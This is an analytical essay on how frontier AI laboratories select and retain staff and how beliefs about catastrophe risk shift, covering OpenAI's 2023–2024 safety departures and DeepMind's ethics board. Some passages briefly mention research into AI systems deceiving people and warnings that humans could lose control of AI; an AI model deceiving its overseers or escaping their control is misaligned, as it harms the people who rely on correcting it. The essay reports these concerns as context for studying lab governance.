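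We don't know what Meta's researchers believe, because no one has surveyed the recruits from other laboratories or the FAIR staff they displaced. The recruits may well be more worried, which would raise the average level of concern at Meta even if no one changed their mind. LeCun's scepticism may last longer at AMI Labs than it did at Meta, because he chose AMI's purpose at the start and the people who join him presumably know what he thinks about both language models and extinction.

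## Who chooses to work at a frontier laboratory, and who is chosen?

Some of the people Meta and its rivals recruit think advanced AI is fairly safe. But someone who is very worried about it can also take the job, because they believe their work there will do more good than harm.

Suppose a researcher puts the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 25% if a particular laboratory is at the frontier and 30% if it is not. She takes a job there because she thinks the laboratory lowers the risk by five percentage points. Another researcher is much less worried about extinction, but he puts the risk at 6% with the laboratory at the frontier and 5% without it, so he refuses the job.

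Laboratories may select people who think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, or people who think the laboratory's work is good for the world on balance. People in the second group may still be terrified of a catastrophe.

One employee makes only a small difference to a laboratory, but even a small difference matters when extinction is at stake. If the first researcher raises her laboratory's chance of being at the frontier by one in ten thousand, she lowers the risk of extinction by five in a million (0.05 × 0.0001), which saves an expected 40,000 of the about eight billion people alive. If she has her two estimates the wrong way round, she instead causes an expected 40,000 deaths. Nobody can estimate either risk to within five percentage points, so whether she lowers or raises the risk of extinction is mostly a matter of judgement, and a large salary may affect which judgement she finds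 plausible.

A hypothetical pool of 1,000 qualified researchers illustrates how this affects a laboratory's staff. In it, 300 put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and 700 put it at 2%.

| Estimate of risk | Thinks the laboratory makes the world safer? | Researchers | Share who join | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 20% | No | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| 2% | Yes | 300 | 40% | 120 |
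| 2% | No | 400 | 20% | 80 |

The average estimate of catastrophe risk is 7.4% among all 1,000 researchers and 6.7% among the 270 who join, so a survey of risk estimates alone would show almost no selection. But 40% of all researchers think the laboratory makes the world safer, compared with 67% of those who join. Among worried researchers, the share is a third overall and 86% among those who join. Someone who talked only to worried researchers inside laboratories would wrongly conclude that most worried researchers favour building frontier AI.

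Staff may also adopt the net-positive belief after they join, since it is unpleasant to think that your job makes the world worse.

### Believers and sceptics

Some evidence on who joins frontier laboratories comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier laboratories, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits.

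Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Current laboratory staff mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Everyone at a laboratory said that colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself and that the company encouraged this. Some academics had hardly thought about it. One PhD student said that people who raised such ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

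Interviewees explained the divide in several ways. A former laboratory researcher said that people on the inside had watched AI improve at first hand and had seen the sceptics' arguments fail, which would mean that individuals changed their beliefs because of what they saw. Laboratory staff also pointed to selection, since "deep believers" often leave academia to join laboratories. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that laboratories depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what AI will do.

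The "deep believers" seem to believe mainly that AI will soon be very powerful, not that it will be safe or dangerous. This belief makes a high estimate of catastrophe risk more likely, because few people fear a technology they expect to stall, but it also makes the work more exciting. Laboratories could therefore attract people who are both more worried and more enthusiastic than the average academic, without selecting for either attitude. However, one laboratory researcher said that some colleagues doubted AI would match human intelligence, and that even they took part in these discussions.

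The study is too small to show how much selection matters. Even if the seven current laboratory staff had been a random sample, all seven could have reported regular discussions when only about two-thirds of laboratory researchers have them. In fact, Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 participants through papers on topics such as self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops, and ten through other participants or professional contacts, including some from the AI safety fellowship that funded the study. People who find the subject silly were probably less likely to give up an hour for it, although Field and colleagues deliberately sought people who disagreed. Only one member of the team coded the themes in the transcripts, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to classify some of the answers.

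In Field's 2025 survey, industry staff were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. This complicates the contrast, but most people in the AI industry don't work at a frontier laboratory, so both results may be right.

### Do people who share a mission work for less?

Economists have studied what happens when workers care about their employer's purpose. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model an employer who offers a worker a bonus if a project succeeds. The worker's effort determines the chance of success, and the employer cannot observe it. Some workers also value success for its own sake, provided that they share the employer's mission. In the simplest case, where the worker has no good alternative job:

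effort = bonus + value the worker places on success

best bonus = ½ × (value the employer places on success − value the worker places on it)

If the employer values success at 0.6, the model gives these results:

| Value the worker places on success | Bonus | Chance of success | Employer's expected gain before fixed wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.25 |

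The most committed worker gets the smallest bonus and works hardest. When other employers compete for the worker, the bonus rises, but it is still smaller than a less committed worker would get. Employers and workers with the same mission tend to pair up because each gains more from that match than from any other.

A laboratory whose staff think it makes the world safer should therefore be able to pay them less than a rival would have to offer. In 2025 Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's enormous offers to Anthropic staff, according to OODA Loop, because he thought it unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. He said people were staying anyway. This fits the model, but it's weak evidence that they sacrificed money. Anthropic's staff also held shares in the company, which have since become extremely valuable, so someone who cared only about money might have stayed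 too.

Besley and Ghatak warn that matching workers to an organization's mission makes the organization conservative, because people who joined for one mission lose motivation if it changes. This could be a serious problem for a laboratory that recruits people who believe in building frontier AI carefully. If its leaders concluded that nobody should build frontier AI, they would have to persuade employees who had joined to build it.

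### Do scrupulous people stay away?

Some people think frontier laboratories are doing something wrong, and economists have studied how people decide whether to take work that some consider immoral. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Florian Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) asked people to rate how immoral various industries were and compared the ratings with Swiss wages. (He is not the Schneider who proposed attraction-selection-attrition.) Industries rated as more immoral, such as tobacco and weapons, paid more. After adjusting for workers' experience and other characteristics, wages were 7% to 15% higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality, depending on the industries and raters. Those industries may differ in other ways that raise pay, so the team also ran two experiments.

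In the first, 240 participants played a game in which they could lie about a die roll to earn more, at a cost to another player and to a children's charity. The team classed the 28% who lied for gain as less scrupulous. Participants then competed for simulated jobs. Some jobs required giving a client dishonest advice that would reduce a donation for malaria treatment, while the others required only honest advice. The less scrupulous applied for the dishonest jobs 91% of the time and everyone else 62% of the time, but the two groups behaved alike when the jobs were honest. With fewer applicants, the dishonest jobs paid about 2.6 Swiss francs more per round than the honest ones, whose wage settled near 2.9 francs.

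A scrupulous person in that experiment could reduce the harm by refusing to work, because some jobs then stayed empty. Workers in frontier AI often say that if they refused, the laboratory would hire someone else. They may add that they can do some good from inside. The second experiment, with 354 participants, made both claims true. The harmful job was to spread a false statement about gun deaths and move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. Computer players filled any vacancies, so refusing did not reduce the harm. An employee could pay 0.2 francs to reduce the net shift in donations by 0.4 francs, which the computer players never did.

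The more scrupulous participants applied for the job 79% of the time, compared with 97% for the less scrupulous, and were 21.5 percentage points less likely to get it. Anyone who cared only about the outcome should have wanted the job. One participant gave up the day's earnings and left the room, knowing that this would not affect the final donations. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people avoid such work largely because they do not want to be personally involved in it.

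Laboratories may similarly lose worried people who accept the argument for joining but can't bear to take part. Most of the scrupulous participants did apply, though, so a good argument for working from inside probably persuades many people. The experiments used students in Zurich and small sums. Few participants thought that helping the gun lobby was ethical, whereas people disagree much more about frontier AI. The researcher in the 25% and 30% example thinks her job is virtuous, so these results may not apply to her. Very few people can do the work at AI laboratories, so high salaries there don't show that people think it is immoral.

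To the researchers' surprise, employees, once hired, paid to limit the damage in about 34% of harmful jobs but paid to increase the benefit in only 17% of equivalent jobs that helped the gun-safety group. This may be partly because the harmful jobs paid more, so those employees could better afford it. Across both kinds of job, scrupulous employees paid more often than the others (40% against 16%). Some people who accept a questionable job therefore still care about its effects, but an employer that drives away scrupulous people probably loses some restraint.

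### How laboratories choose

A laboratory can try to recruit people who share its beliefs. Anthropic describes its mission of building reliable and steerable AI in its job advertisements, and has asked candidates on its application form why they want to work there. Shaya Zarkesh has doubts about the company but thinks it selects altruistic people.

Questions about a laboratory's mission are a weak test of applicants, who can learn the right answers. Suppose 40% of applicants sincerely share the mission. If 90% of them and 60% of the others answer convincingly, 50% of those who pass share the mission, only slightly more than the original 40%. A company's public statements may affect who joins more than these questions do, since people who dislike its stated purpose don't apply. SignalFire (2025), a venture-capital firm that tracks technology workers, estimates that candidates accept 95% of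 Anthropic's job offers. If that is right, most people who would refuse to work there drop out before Anthropic makes an offer.

80,000 Hours, a careers charity that regards AI catastrophe as one of the world's most pressing problems, has encouraged some safety-minded people to take jobs at frontier companies, while warning that many roles could do harm by speeding up AI development. A researcher who follows this advice may think that her laboratory makes the world more dangerous but that her own safety work makes it less so, and she may even be glad to see the laboratory close.

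### Who stays, and who moves

Two companies have published figures on how people move between laboratories. SignalFire used LinkedIn profiles to measure how many employees were still at a company two years after joining. Its figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. It gave its results to Nolan (2026), who reported them in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

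| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each departure (Zeki Data) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 in 2025 |

Both firms benefit from publicity. SignalFire invests in AI start-ups and promotes its tracking system as an advantage over other investors, while Zeki sells data analysis. Their figures may still be accurate, but neither firm asked why people stayed. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's retention to its culture and the autonomy it gives researchers. Share awards that employees would lose by leaving could have the same effect, and so could the non-compete agreements that Fortune (2025) says rivals were using to keep researchers. Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is also only two points.

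SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. These ratios fit the idea that worried researchers moved to the laboratory with the most worried founders. But SignalFire says some movement from a large, long-established team to a fashionable start-up is to be expected. A difference in size alone can produce an uneven ratio. If two companies have 4,000 and 1,000 engineers, and 1% of each move to the other in a year, 40 people go one way and 10 go the other.

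Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic's leaders talk about catastrophe far more than Meta's do, so fear of catastrophe can't be what most of these people had in common. Five current and former employees told Nolan that the reasons for leaving included rivals' pay, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race and the prospect of valuable shares. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research laboratory before 2023 were suddenly asked to build products. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research. Those who chose Anthropic could still have been more worried about catastrophe than those who chose Meta.

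Zeki's figures also suggest that recruits now affect the mix of beliefs at the fastest-growing laboratories much more than leavers do. Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year since 2022, with 22 hires for each departure. At those rates, a team of 100 would hire about 159 people in a year and lose 7, so more than 60% of its 252 members would be new by the end of the year. OpenAI's staff grew by 97% a year, and the same calculation gives 118 hires and 21 departures, so about 60% would be new there too. These estimates are rough because they combine average growth over several years with one year's hiring ratio, but even a wave of resignations would change such a team less than its ordinary recruitment does.

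Many of the newcomers to laboratories are not researchers. SignalFire (2026) found that recruitment and personnel staff made up 9.2% of the workforce at six AI laboratories, finance staff 5.1% and lawyers 2.3%, all higher shares than at the largest technology companies. A laboratory presumably chooses accountants mainly for their accounting skills, so as it hires more of them, its average estimate of catastrophe risk could move towards that of the general public, even if the people who train its models do not change their views.

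## Who left OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, and what remained?

OpenAI more than doubled its staff in the year after November 2023, while losing about half the people whose job was to make very powerful AI safe. Hiring also changed who worked there, and some of the people who arrived later seem to have been as worried about catastrophe as those who left, although critics often cite the departures as proof that the company stopped caring about it.

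### The founders' worries

In OpenAI's launch announcement of 11 December 2015, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the possible benefits of human-level AI were difficult to grasp, and so was the harm it might do if people made or used it badly (OpenAI, 2015). They made OpenAI a nonprofit because they wanted a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. Elon Musk, who co-chaired the new organization with Sam Altman, had used stronger language. He thought AI was arguably the "biggest existential threat to mankind", according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2015).

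OpenAI's 2015 announcement originally said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quoted that wording. The version now on OpenAI's website still carries the 2015 date but omits "safely". Someone may have removed the word only to fix a clumsy phrase.

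OpenAI has also changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The 2024 version cut the statement to one sentence, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and removed any mention of safety (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). That sentence is nearly word for word the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which has a whole section on safety, so the deletion is weaker evidence that OpenAI's views on safety changed than it looks.

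The charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and help it instead. Typically, this would apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. Anthropic's founders, several of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, later gave much the same reason for building frontier models.

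Unlike Ernst Abbe's statutes at Zeiss, which were legally binding, OpenAI's promise depended on its leaders deciding that a rival was both close to AGI and careful. People rarely think that well of a competitor. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, does not repeat the promise, as Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* points out. The charter was still on OpenAI's website two months later.

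### The board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Sutskever, a director and the chief scientist, voted for the dismissal. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought Altman back, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever apologized for his part in the affair, according to Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*.

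The founders had given the nonprofit control of the company so that its directors could put the mission first. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company when nearly all its employees had threatened to leave.

It is less clear that the board dismissed Altman over safety. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that Altman had earlier berated one director, Helen Toner, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and found it unjustified, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. OpenAI summarized the review more mildly, attributing the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It said the board had been entitled to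 act, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

The staff letter is also weak evidence of what employees thought about catastrophe. Most of them had shares to protect, and the signatories included people who were openly worried about AGI, such as Sutskever himself and Miles Brundage, who resigned a year later.

The board changed more than the staff did that month. Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, thought their removal decided the company's direction. "There was no turning back after that," he told Goldman (2024).

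### Who left, and what they said

The Decoder counted seven departures among staff working on AGI safety between November 2023 and May 2024, and Goldman named eight more by late August. The table also includes the two directors and several prominent people from other parts of the company. Three of those resigned on the same day in September, as Hetzner (2024) describes in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*.

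| Date | Who left | Stated reason | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley (directors) | Part of the deal that brought Altman back | Not employees |
| February 2024 | William Saunders | Told the US Senate later that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI | Not given |
| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov | OpenAI dismissed them over alleged leaks | Aschenbrenner started an investment fund |
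| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly | A forecasting nonprofit |
| By May 2024 | Cullen O'Keefe | None given | A legal research institute |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | A project of personal importance; said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI | His own company, Safe Superintelligence |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Anthropic |
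| By August 2024 | Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato, Jeffrey Wu | None given | Not given |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | To concentrate on alignment; said lack of support was not the reason | Anthropic |
| August 2024 | Suchir Balaji | Thought OpenAI was breaking copyright law and that chatbots did more harm than good | Not given |
| September 2024 | Mira Murati, Bob McGrew, Barret Zoph | Time to explore; a break; the next phase of a career | Murati and Zoph started a company |
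| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Fewer limits on publishing, and more independence | Nonprofit policy work |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng | Wanted to explore something new | Joined Murati's company |

Only three of the 21 employees in the table (Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike) said they left because they distrusted OpenAI's approach to AGI. Eight gave no reason. Balaji thought his work was harmful, but he was not talking about extinction.

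The silence is hard to interpret because, since at least 2019, OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifetime promises not to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and believed he was giving up at least 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's shares for refusing, according to The Decoder. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released former staff from their promises.

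Hirschman thought that people who leave an organization can go on criticizing it from outside. OpenAI's agreements made departing employees choose between doing so and keeping their money. More people therefore probably left over safety before the summer of 2024 than said so, and warm farewells from that period are weak evidence. People who left later were freer to speak, so Schulman's praise for OpenAI's support of alignment research when he left for a rival is stronger evidence.

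Turnover had also been heavy before 2024. Four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 had 29 OpenAI authors in total, and only five of the 29 still worked there in October 2024. If OpenAI had kept 67% of its people every two years, the rate SignalFire later measured, about eleven would have remained after five years. The founding of Anthropic explains some of the difference. By Hetzner's count, only three of OpenAI's eleven founders remained by September 2024, one of them on leave.

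### The end of Superalignment

Sutskever and Leike had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out within four years how people could keep control of AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it then had, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. *Fortune* later reported that the team never received the promised 20%.

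OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Schulman took over its alignment work and left the company three months later. In October, OpenAI also closed Brundage's AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Brundage said that neither OpenAI nor any other laboratory was ready, and he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He still encouraged people to join the company, as long as they took their effect on its culture seriously.

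### From 30 to 16

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described people "individually giving up". In the reply Goldman quotes, OpenAI did not offer a different figure. It said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

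Kokotajlo had left four months before he gave the count, so he must have relied partly on friends still there. His count of departures is probably more reliable than his count of those who remained. The Decoder and Goldman together name 15 people who left, close to the 14 implied by Kokotajlo's figures. It is also unclear whether the 16 he counted as remaining included any safety researchers OpenAI hired during the year.

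OpenAI's total staff grew from about 770 in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024. The share of staff working on AGI safety therefore fell both because safety staff left and because the company grew.

| | AGI-safety staff | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 770 | 3.9% |
| If only the safety staff had shrunk | 16 | 770 | 2.1% |
| If only the company had grown | 30 | 1,700 | 1.8% |
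| After | 16 | 1,700 | 0.9% |

How much of the fall came from growth depends on the order in which we make the two changes. If the departures come first, growth explains 38% of the fall in percentage points. If growth comes first, it explains 72%. Logarithms avoid the problem by turning the two proportional changes into a sum:

ln(0.94 ÷ 3.90) = ln(16 ÷ 30) + ln(770 ÷ 1,700)

−1.42 = −0.63 − 0.79

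Growth contributes 0.79 of the 1.42, or 56%, and departures the other 44%. Even if nobody had left, the share would have fallen by more than half. To keep it at 3.9%, OpenAI would have needed about 66 people working on AGI safety in October 2024, so it would have had to replace the 14 who left and add another 36.

Kokotajlo's count ends in August, but the larger headcount is from October. If OpenAI had 1,500 staff in August, growth would explain 51% of the fall instead of 56%. Small corrections like this don't change the general conclusion that growth and departures mattered about equally.

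The more serious limitation is that the figures count jobs, not beliefs. An engineer working on ChatGPT may think catastrophe more likely than a safety researcher does. If AGI-safety staff put the risk of catastrophe at 30% on average and everyone else put it at 5%, the company's average would have fallen only from 6.0% to 5.2%, because safety staff were a small group to begin with. Nobody knows what the newcomers thought, but if they averaged 4% instead of 5%, that alone would have lowered the average by more than the 14 departures did.

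The departures may have mattered more for what other employees heard. In a meeting of twenty randomly chosen employees, the chance that at least one worked on AGI safety would have fallen from 55% to 17%. Real meetings aren't random, and most safety researchers presumably spent their days with one another, but employees elsewhere in the company had fewer safety researchers to argue with.

### What remained

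OpenAI kept working on catastrophe risk after it closed these teams. Kokotajlo said some Superalignment researchers had moved to other teams, where they could do similar work. Brundage's staff also went elsewhere in the company. In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical decisions. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, joined the board that August and now chairs the committee. The committee has final authority over releases of new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

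The Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks, outlasted Superalignment. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both accounts agree that senior staff in different teams now handle different risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single team considers all the risks together any more.

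Earlier that July, Johannes Heidecke had left after two years as head of safety systems. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that the company had made safety staff answer to a research leader. The change could help safety researchers by bringing them closer to the people who train the models, but it could also leave them with a boss whose success depends on better models.

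OpenAI had also hired people whom a count of only the original 30 would miss. Tomek Korbak came from Anthropic, and Mikita Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI intern in 2019, returned in 2025 after leading a team at Britain's AI Security Institute.

In September 2026 another former employee, Paul Christiano, returned to OpenAI as a director. He had led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the American government on AI. He has warned that AI is advancing so fast that people could soon lose control of it permanently, with disastrous results. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, Jordan News reports.

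Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. According to the nonprofit's more precise announcement, the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, but made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His influence will therefore depend mainly on the committee. If the committee can stop a release in practice, one director who thinks the company is on a dangerous course could matter more than several researchers who share that view.

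### Did the people who stayed come to think alike?

Kokotajlo argued in 2024 that the majority's opinion and people's incentives determine which views seem reasonable inside a company, so it is no surprise when employees conclude that humanity will benefit if their company wins the race to AGI. He also described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI. Brundage warned his colleagues about groupthink when he left, though he thought people overestimated the risks of speaking up.

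Evidence from 2026 suggests that OpenAI's workforce did not hold uniform views. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition on the pace of AI development. That is 13 times the number of AGI-safety staff that Kokotajlo remembered, and equal to about half of OpenAI's workforce in November 2023. The company was much larger by 2026, so the signatories were probably a minority, and their signatures don't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

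The letter is also evidence about OpenAI's culture. Three researchers wrote it in October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, and said that until then they had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They had little reason to flatter the company that had just fired them, although praising its old culture helped them argue that OpenAI was abandoning it. OpenAI's research leaders agreed that there had been open debate, which they called "often spirited and highly critical" in a reply quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

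The two sides disagree about the dismissals. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports his claim that a manager told him he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had been given access to it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

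Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, likewise said his supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. Even if OpenAI had good grounds each time, employees who work with outsiders may become more cautious. The three researchers say this is already happening. David Robinson, head of the safety department according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, has since resigned, blaming the company's culture and its approach to AI.

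Employees can also keep dissenting without changing what their company does. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI could have such priorities even if half its researchers objected to them.

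Outsiders may soon learn a little more. On 16 November OpenAI announced that it would let four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that the agreements fall short of that, but welcomes them and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

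The restrictions matter most when assessors try to learn what employees think. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Under these terms, an employee who thinks the company is heading for catastrophe would probably not want to tell an assessor.

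## Do acquisitions, group hirings and spin-offs carry views of risk between companies?

Most people change laboratories one at a time, but some move in groups. A large company may buy a smaller one or hire most of its staff, or a few colleagues may leave to start a rival together, as Anthropic's founders did. People who agree about catastrophe risk might hold on to their view more easily if they move together, because they can keep talking to one another, but they might still lose it once most of their colleagues are strangers.

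### What moves with people in ordinary industries

Burton, Sørensen and Beckman (2002) argue in *Coming from good stock* that founders of Silicon Valley start-ups who previously worked at certain well-known firms hear about more opportunities and seem less risky to investors. Start-ups with such founders were more likely to be innovators, and the innovators among them found outside funding more easily. The University of Chicago's *Coming from Good Stock* gives the example of Donna Dubinsky, who built a career at Apple and Claris before she co-founded Palm Computing.

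These results concern strategy and money, not opinions. In a separate chapter, Burton observed that researchers had done little systematic work on what influences founders' decisions about employing people. A well-known researcher from OpenAI or Google can probably raise money whether or not she fears that AI could cause human extinction.

When a company is bought, its staff often leave soon afterwards. J. Daniel Kim of the Wharton School compared workers who joined a company when it bought their start-up with workers it hired in the usual way. He used American census records from 1990 to 2011, covering 3,700 acquisitions, 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires, according to Teknovation.biz. In the first year, 33% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience, as Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's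 why*.

Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, attributes the difference to choice, since regular hires decide to join their new employer while most acquired workers have no say in the sale. The later version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found that the difference was smaller when workers had been at the start-up longer, when its founders stayed, and when the buyer kept it as a separate unit.

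Kim did not measure beliefs, but people who leave within a year have little time to influence anyone. His figures may overstate how often this happens after recent AI deals, though. Many of these are acqui-hires, deals made mainly to obtain a company's staff, often by hiring them and licensing the technology. Staff hired this way each receive a job offer, which they can refuse.

Acquisitions can also lead employees to leave and take their ideas with them. Kim, in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, found that being acquired substantially raised the rate at which a startup's workers founded companies, perhaps because the new owner neglected their ideas. After the drug maker Lilly bought the biotechnology company Hybritech, former Hybritech staff started several of Lilly's competitors.

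### What DeepMind's founders believed

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, was the most openly worried about extinction. In a 2011 interview for the online forum LessWrong, he put the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity within about a year of human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that nobody had a good estimate. *What is superintelligence?* (2016) quotes him as calling AI "the number one risk for this century". At the end of 2011, his forecast for human-level AI had a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025.

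Hassabis wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Suleyman pressed hardest for an ethics and safety board, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026).

Not all of DeepMind's backers shared Legg's fear. Peter Thiel invested £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million. According to *DeepMind and Google*, an article from *1843* magazine, Thiel said in a 2009 talk that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity, the moment when AI transforms the world, taking too long to arrive.

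### What Google promised

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Reports of the price range from $400 million to $600 million. The other bidder was Facebook, which had just hired Yann LeCun. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology, as Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*.

The promise went further than an advisory committee. 9to5Google, summarizing the *1843* article, describes an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. The agreement also gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". The board's membership was secret, but all three founders were rumoured to be members.

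The board formally gave the founders' fears a place in a much larger company, but outsiders saw almost nothing of it. In January 2016 Hassabis told *The Guardian* that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well" and that its discussions were confidential. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that the board had met only once, in 2015.

The agreement also had a gap, because a board that controls only AGI has no say over earlier systems. Somebody has to decide when a system counts as AGI, and until then the owner can make every commercial decision.

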